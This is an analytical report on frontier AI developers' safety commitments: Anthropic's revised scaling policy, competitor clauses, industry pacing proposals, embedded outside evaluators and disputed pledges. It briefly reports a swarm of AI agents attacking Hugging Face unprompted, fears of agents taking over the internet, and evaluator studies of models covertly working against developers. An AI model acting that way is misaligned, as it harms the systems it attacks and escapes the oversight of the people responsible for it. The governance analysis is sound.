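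The first Risk Report came out with version 3.0. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds in the table and, where relevant, whether it is meeting its own recommendations for the industry. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk and describe notable departures from the safeguards in the previous report. If it decides that the industry as a whole is imposing high risks, and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to rivals' models, it must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

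These duties could make the gap between commitments and recommendations more useful to outsiders, because Anthropic must revisit it several times a year. The company still writes the report and decides what to omit from the public version. It must commission an outside review only for heavily redacted reports on models that can automate research, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

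Karnofsky defends the high threshold for requiring outside review. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise Anthropic with great authority, and the company could not easily answer in public without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also scarce. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. When he wrote, Anthropic had tried a partial review of one of its four areas of risk and was arranging one for its first Risk Report. He admits that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower and that Anthropic set it so high partly for lack of time.

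The separation is imperfect. In the table, under automated research, Anthropic writes that it "will" complete significant security projects, though similar projects appear among the Roadmap goals that it says are not hard commitments. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the column only summarises plans from elsewhere, but a reader of the table alone could reasonably take "will" as a firm promise.

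### Karnofsky's reasons for the change

Karnofsky thinks a public target helps most when it is "ambitious but achievable". His best example is Anthropic's work to prevent jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. To meet the ASL-3 standard, engineers had to build classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and made sure partner companies selling the models used the same checks. Most of these people had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

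Security went less well. Some staff thought ASL-3 required protection even against skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier standard in mind, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it without some of its most demanding work. He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from dull improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack.

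He says the ASL-4 targets motivated people least. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he were trying to beat his own record than if he were trying to beat the world record.

Karnofsky also believes that the old thresholds distorted risk assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop on its own. That would have greatly harmed the company and, he thought, done little good for the public. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not yet dangerous enough or that safeguards were on track. He does not think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he expects people to write more honestly about risk when an alarming conclusion no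 longer triggers a shutdown.

His last main argument is about what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests could not show whether someone could use the models to make a weapon. Laboratory studies could be more informative, but by the time researchers finished one, Anthropic had more powerful models.

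Karnofsky argues that a pause in the grey zone would come too early to convince anyone else. He expects that other companies would see a chance to overtake Anthropic, and that officials would think it was raising a false alarm. He accepts that a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not trust himself to define them in advance. Anthropic's policy still allows it to pause whenever it chooses.

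Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it had to invoke its exception for reckless competitors. Karnofsky thinks this might have been defensible. He preferred to act early because staff would otherwise have had two incompatible plans, and because if Anthropic abandoned a promise at the last moment, other companies would learn that they could drop their own promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

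Karnofsky's grey-zone argument is the strongest of the three because it rests on something that happened, although outsiders have had to take Anthropic's word for much of it. The argument about pressure is harder to assess because it relies on his account of how colleagues felt. As an Anthropic employee married to the company's president, he had reasons to favour the change. But his account is more believable because it was awkward for an employee to admit.

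### What the critics say, and his replies

Many readers accepted that the old targets were unrealistic but objected to how Anthropic had presented them. One commenter said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that they had urged him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He cited a public exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had dismissed the complaint that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause.

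Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy required at the time, and that the policy had been very clear. He had not said that Anthropic would never change it. The commenter compared this to a website that assures a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The website could truthfully say that it had only described the old policy, but the user would still feel cheated. The commenter believed that a policy is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time.

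The comparison is persuasive about what people heard, but it goes too far if it means that no revisable promise counts. Governments can repeal laws, and people still rely on them because repeal is slow and public. Karnofsky similarly rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise the RSP whenever it liked, because the new version took a year of hard work after he began pushing for it in February 2025. Anthropic must also publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. These rules make revision harder and prevent secret changes. But the people who make the promise still decide whether to withdraw it, which is a serious weakness when keeping it would require a large sacrifice from them.

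Critics also said people had relied on the promise. The commenter who made the privacy comparison recalled telling people that China would steal the weights of any very powerful American model, and being told that Anthropic was committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. He believed the confidence of Anthropic's staff had led people in AI safety to make bad strategic decisions. Another commenter said people had chosen careers partly because of the promise to pause.

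Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it. A commenter familiar with AI security said nobody in their discussions of protection against state attackers had ever mentioned Anthropic's RSP. The first critic replied that he had meant people outside the security field. The anecdotal evidence on both sides suggests that some people misunderstood how firm the promise was, but doesn't show how many of them changed their plans because of it.

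Karnofsky largely agrees with his critics about the misunderstanding. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also points out that the policy always allowed changes if other developers did not follow similar rules, and that he had discussed such exceptions in his earlier writing. The first critic accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent and directed his complaint at other employees. It is hard to defend the old presentation by citing these exceptions, since Anthropic's own staff had apparently encouraged people to overlook them.

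Another critic thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong lesson from the pressure on its risk assessments. If fear of a pause tempts staff to understate danger, the critic argued, outsiders should doubt that the company can govern itself. Removing the pause may make the reports more honest, but it also leaves Anthropic free to release very unsafe models. The grey zone did not reassure the critic either, because a company that cannot measure a risk has more reason to be careful. The first version of the RSP had also stated that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse Anthropic's.

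Karnofsky answered that he had described ordinary psychological pressure, such as reluctance to admit a mistake, not orders from executives. He also disputed that stricter promises are always safer, arguing that the looser policy could reduce risk overall if a pause by Anthropic would do little to slow the rest of the industry and flexible plans would lead to better safeguards. He had worked on other projects that changed almost beyond recognition, and had expected the same of a completely new kind of safety policy. The critic replied that changing a project is different from withdrawing a safety commitment.

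The disagreement depends mainly on what each of them expects a pause to achieve. If a pause by a leading company would persuade governments or rivals to slow down, Anthropic gave up a valuable promise. If everyone else would carry on, the promise was mostly a risk to Anthropic, and its leaders would probably have dropped it when the time came to pause. No leading developer had tested either prediction when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

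### What the change tells regulators

Karnofsky says regulators might conclude that the recommendations are "just cheap talk", because companies keep saying what safety would require but do not plan to do it. Or they might conclude that Anthropic cannot keep the risks low without regulation, so governments should not leave safety to the companies. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true. He also thinks companies were never going to make long unilateral pauses, and he would rather regulators knew that.

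A regulator who treats Anthropic's recommendations as empty talk will ignore them and require only what companies already do. One who believes competition prevents Anthropic from following them may turn them into rules that bind every developer. Karnofsky has noticed that officials care a great deal about whether companies can adopt a safety practice without slowing down, which makes the first response more likely. Anthropic may have made stronger safeguards look less practical by dropping its promise to adopt them.

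Anthropic can make the second lesson more convincing by lobbying for its own recommendations. One commenter complained that Karnofsky had put the sentence "We can't leave this up to the companies" deep in a long post, when Anthropic should be repeating it as loudly as possible. Another replied that Anthropic already supported regulation, funded political groups that campaign for it and was trying out external audits. The first commenter objected that none of this would force the company to stop releasing dangerous models.

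Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. They argued that if only strong regulation can solve the collective action problem, the company should press harder for it, though they recognised that the political climate made this difficult. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals, which came after they wrote, moved from disclosure towards enforcement and are some evidence that the company is serious about its recommendations.

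### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund stress that their review gives their own views, not GovAI's. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied the new version.

They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. It would cause much less alarm if Anthropic acknowledged high risk in a Risk Report and then justified deployment. They worry less about this than some critics do, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause.

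In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have formally kept the promise but used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the overall risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something else in return. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

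That is a good argument for correcting a promise that Anthropic no longer expected to keep, but it does not excuse letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund acknowledge that some people now trust the company less. They also fear that other developers, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without publishing comparable reports.

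They value the Risk Reports most for covering models that Anthropic uses internally and for explaining its decisions to go ahead, which they say no other frontier company does in a structured way. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Neither promise would cost much or depend on what rival companies do, so the collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

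## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

A company can hire more safety staff whatever its rivals do, but pausing development does much less good if another company builds the same dangerous model a few months later. A developer that is willing to pause, but not alone, can use a *competitor clause*, a provision that makes a safety commitment depend on what other developers do.

With a competitor clause, the imaginary developer could promise to protect its weights from foreign governments within a year of its two main rivals doing so. Outsiders could hold the company to its ideal once the rivals had acted. Until then, it would be bound only by its existing promise to stop criminal groups.

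A competitor clause can also release a company from a promise. The developer could commit to stopping foreign governments now, but reserve the right to drop that protection if a rival moved ahead without it. Whether a clause starts a promise or ends it matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because a company without proof of their conduct is bound only if its promise is already in force.

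### The wording of four clauses

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a release clause that METR suggested in 2023 for companies' scaling policies. The clause would let a company keep building more powerful models without adequate safeguards if it believed that other developers' progress was creating unacceptably high risks. The company would first have to try every other way of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and it would have to keep working with governments to limit everyone's progress, including its own. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities, though not the public, that it was using the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe".

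Few executives would want to tell a government that their product posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, so METR's clause would have been hard to use as a way out. Karnofsky now says he would soften the language about immediate and unacceptable risk, because tests have revealed less about the danger than he expected. A milder admission would be more accurate if the evidence is unclear, but it would also make the clause easier to use.

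The current policy from Anthropic works in the other direction. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it has one. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
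- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the improvement, but will not necessarily delay anything.

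"Highly capable" here means a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The promises to delay therefore do not cover a model that could help an expert team build a new biological weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers. They also do not cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that worried METR. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances but does not promise to.

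The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had built or released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they were stronger.

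Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if only some companies used them. It wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both companies may have changed these terms since.

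| Clause | Who decides | Evidence needed | What the company must disclose | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template, 2023 | The company | A belief that rivals' progress is unacceptably dangerous, after trying other remedies | To staff, board and state authorities: that it is using the clause and its scaling is no longer safe | The promise still binds |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The clause names nobody; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decisions on risk | Clear or strong evidence about rivals' models or safeguards | No announcement that a situation applies, though its Risk Reports must sometimes discuss rivals | No duty to delay |
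| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Rigorous confirmation of a rival's dangerous model and weaker safeguards | To the public: the change, and support for its claim to be safer than the rival | The requirement stays |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The last column may matter most in practice, because companies know little about their rivals' safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

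### A two-company game

A simple game shows when a competitor clause can help. Two companies each choose whether to pause or race, and their payoffs reflect everything they care about, including profits and the risk of a catastrophe.

| | Company B pauses | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 or 5 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 3 or 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

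Suppose first that a company racing alone gets a payoff of 3. A joint pause is then stable, because a company that broke away would see its payoff fall from 4 to 3. A joint race is stable too, since pausing alone would reduce a company's payoff from 2 to 0.

The outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. At even odds, pausing is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. Two companies that would both prefer a mutual pause may therefore race because neither is confident enough that the other will pause.

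If a lone racer gets 5, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting each other to pause is no longer enough to make them pause. A company that expects its rival to pause gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing, and one that expects its rival to race gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though both would have preferred the 4 from a joint pause.

Now suppose A promises to pause for as long as B does and resume racing if B races. If each company can see what the other is doing, B can no longer race alone for long. It has to choose between a joint pause worth 4 and a joint race worth 2, so it should pause even though racing alone would have been worth 5. The promise also protects A, which gets close to 2 rather than 0 if B cheats and A notices quickly.

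The checks do not have to be instant. If B can race in secret for a fraction *d* of the pause before A notices, cheating is worth 5*d* + 2(1 − *d*), or 2 + 3*d*. That is less than 4 as long as *d* is below two-thirds, so in a year-long pause B would have to hide its work for more than eight months to gain anything. But a head start in AI could be worth far more, especially if the models help build their successors. If racing alone were worth 11 instead of 5, B would gain from cheating if it could hide its work for about 12 weeks.

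Another weakness of conditional promises is that if two companies each promise to stop only after the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their word. One of them has to stop first, or both need a common signal to stop. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested using the results of safety tests as that signal. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work, and they would all resume only after taking adequate precautions.

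Karnofsky doubts that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the game, such a company might value a joint pause at only 1, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or because a pause would leave it stuck in third place. Under A's conditional promise, it would then get 1 for pausing and 2 for racing, so it would race however good the verification was.

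He declined to name these companies, so outsiders cannot check his judgement. If he is right, a conditional promise cannot persuade such a rival to stop. Only something that changes its incentives, such as a law with penalties, would do that. He still says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible.

### Amodei's three steps

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up work on its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over much of the internet. He thought a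 slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about such dangers from them, but that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
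2. **Coordination among democracies.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", which this report treats as a recommendation, and he did not promise in the essay that Anthropic would slow down alone. Embedded evaluators suit competing companies because, although they do not pause anything, they can give rivals the information needed for a promise that depends on what others do. Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment on pace and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

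Sam Altman replied on 12 September that he agreed about pacing. He also said OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could still withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

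Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Governments were less welcoming. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. Even if Amodei is sincere, this gives his rivals a reason to suspect his proposal and makes them less likely to follow Anthropic without outside verification.

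### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it fills a single page and is voluntary. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking other systems;
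- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls independently;
- give a committee of its board responsibility for overseeing them.

Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported that the signatories committed to these measures whether or not a law required them. Because they signed together, none of them had to go first.

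However, the accord requires less than Amodei asked for. It requires an outside evaluator but does not specify employee-level access, and it sets no limit on the pace of development. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with a much narrower arrangement than the one Altman promised 17 days earlier.

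### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Within about a month, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the METR employees still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted material.

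These terms were hard to secure. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, has the lowest of three tiers of access, which requires evaluators to get Anthropic's approval before publishing.

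OpenAI took about two months, announcing agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is examining the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The fourth, Apollo Research, is studying whether models covertly work against their developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

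Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI has agreed that the staff can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, so readers should at least be able to learn what they were not allowed to see.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could deter the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for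 this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had linked the programme to its White House Accord commitments, which he thought the pilot plausibly satisfied, and had not mentioned the pledge. The accord may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to fall short of the pledge, by giving it a weaker standard it could say it had met. OpenAI could still keep the pledge by widening access after the pilot, since Altman seems to have set no deadline.

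Coordination has progressed less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents. He called for American legislation that would require embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI research done by AI, and pace the industry as a whole. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time, which suggests that some were not yet commitments.

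Amodei thinks a good example can spread without any formal condition. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz liked the idea but suspected that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objected that by trying to lead the industry, Anthropic encourages its rivals to build powerful AI faster as well as more safely.

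### Do conditional promises excuse inaction?

A company whose commitments depend on what competitors do can nearly always point to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's terms are open to this criticism because they require no delay when a careless rival is close behind. Even when Anthropic is ahead, it has to delay only while it believes its lead is significant.

Karnofsky replies that unconditional promises would not produce a pause either. If a company made one mainly to look good, he expects it would abandon the promise as soon as keeping it hurt the company. The public would probably think the promise had been unreasonable all along, and people who care about safety would lose credibility with the public. Anthropic's retreat from its 2023 promise fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence, since Karnofsky led the work on that retreat and the company did not yet have to pause.

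The promises about evaluators are a better test, though a small one, because neither Anthropic nor Altman made them depend on what competitors did. Anthropic largely kept its promise, while OpenAI has so far delivered a narrower version. OpenAI could not blame a rival's inaction, because METR was already working inside Anthropic. Leaving out the competitor clause therefore does not guarantee that a company will keep its promise, but it removes one excuse for breaking it.

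Whether the excuse is legitimate depends on what the company has promised. Outside evaluators, incident reports and honest risk assessments are useful even if no other company adopts them, so a developer has little reason to wait for its rivals. But a company that pauses alone for a long time may lose its position without making anyone much safer. A competitor clause is defensible for a long pause if the company remains bound when the evidence is unclear, lets an outsider check its claims about rivals, and tells the public when it uses the clause. On paper, OpenAI's 2025 terms met the first and third conditions. Anthropic's clause meets none, though its risk reports may reveal some of its reasoning.

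METR could help with the outside check, because it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it found that OpenAI could make a strong argument for the safety of a highly capable model, Anthropic would have some of the evidence needed to trigger its promise to match a rival's protection. But METR's work at OpenAI may be too narrow for such a finding, and METR may not be free to share what it learns. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about every competitor with such a model, so one company that refused to let evaluators in could prevent the promise from ever taking effect.

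## Whether developers keep their commitments and disclose changes to them

The imaginary developer could close the gap between its promise on weight security and its practice by protecting the remaining fifth of its servers. Or it could leave those servers unprotected and edit its policy to promise protection on "most" servers. An auditor comparing the policy with the servers would then find no breach, though thieves could get in as easily as before.

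A commitment can fail because the company does less than it promised or because it weakens the promise. A weakened promise should be easier for outsiders to detect, because they only need to compare the old and new texts.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

The most complete check on the 2023 White House commitments uses evidence only up to the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

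The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, just ahead of Anthropic with 80%. Apple, the latest to sign, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on model-weight security, with an average of 17% and eleven companies on zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. None of the other five companies earned more than two of the three available points, so the average could not exceed 21%.)

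These figures depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do, so they do not show that companies broke almost half their promises. If nobody makes false claims, the average score for a promise is the share of companies that kept it multiplied by the share of those companies that published evidence of it. A score of 17% could mean that 17% of companies kept the promise and all of them documented it, or that 85% kept it and a fifth of them documented it. Companies have good reasons to say little about their defences, so the share that document a kept promise is probably low for security. Even so, at least one company published evidence for each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

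Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish. If a company promised a report on its model's limitations and hasn't published one, it has broken the promise.

Scores can also overstate a company's performance. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study's method could not have uncovered an internal document like Meta's chatbot rulebook. Companies also averaged 92% on watermarking partly because those with no audio or image models passed automatically.

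The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. They suggested that companies report after six months on what they had done to meet each promise, so that readers could see what the companies had changed because of it.

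For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on both public data and information from the companies themselves, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-, and two companies failed that part. Grades for sharing information ranged from B+ to D-.

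The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists scores of 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.28 for OpenAI. On the usual American scale, a B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so both companies narrowly missed a higher grade.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the panel had less evidence about them. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told AFP that the institute's approach did not suit the way it develops AI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the previous edition's survey for the first time.

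The index also grades much more than whether companies keep their word. A company could fail after doing everything it promised, if it promised very little, and another could earn a respectable grade after breaking a promise that people had relied on. Readers therefore can't tell from a grade whether a company kept a particular promise, and someone has to check that promise directly.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

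In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

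Altman first answered that Leike was right and OpenAI had much more to do. That summer, a group of US senators asked whether the company would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that it had always meant this to cover safety work across the whole company.

That answer changed both the amount of computing promised and what it could be used for. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and later had 500,000. The original announcement would have promised the equivalent of 20,000 chips, or 4% of the later total, while a fifth of all its computing resources would be 100,000 chips. But the original promise was for research on controlling superhuman AI, while "safety" across a company could include blocking spam or filtering ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI might have met the new version largely with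 work it needed to do anyway.

Showing that OpenAI broke the original pledge is harder than the headlines suggested. The company had not said how much computing power the team would get each year, so it could have planned to provide most of it near the end of the four years. Ten months of refused requests do not rule that out. However, OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of the pledge, and its answer to the senators did not promise the original share to the same research. On the available evidence, the team probably never got what most readers of the announcement would have expected. Outsiders would need a breakdown of OpenAI's computing use to know how much related work other teams did.

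Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research, using evidence from the months after OpenAI disbanded the team. The point was fair because OpenAI had published such research, but a yes-or-no indicator cannot show a shortfall.

A narrower promise by OpenAI was much easier to check. In October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that required its nonprofit foundation to appoint, within a year, another director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal, called this the "bare minimum" and complained that the two boards still had almost entirely the same members, but it acknowledged that OpenAI had met the requirement. Because the memorandum specified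 the action and the deadline, critics could dispute only whether the requirement was strong enough.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all significant new public models, and had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments.

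Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind told Time that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

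Neither promise set a deadline for publication, so Google has a reasonable defence on the wording. But a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and the public could already use this one. A company that decides for itself when a release stops being "experimental" can also postpone its report indefinitely. Google kept its promise late, though the delay was short and nobody has shown that it caused harm. A much longer delay would have made the promise almost worthless.

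xAI gave its critics a simpler case. Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They also point to an analysis by AI Lab Watch, which found that the model's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI published its final framework in August without those thresholds. The earlier document was only a draft, so xAI could say that it had never finally adopted them. But a reader who saw only the final version would not have known that there had been a line for Grok 4 to cross.

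### Vague wording and weaker wording

Stelling and colleagues examined the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They scored each one from 0% to 100% against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the best passage on each subject from the twelve would have scored 54%. Much of the weakness therefore reflects what companies chose to leave out.

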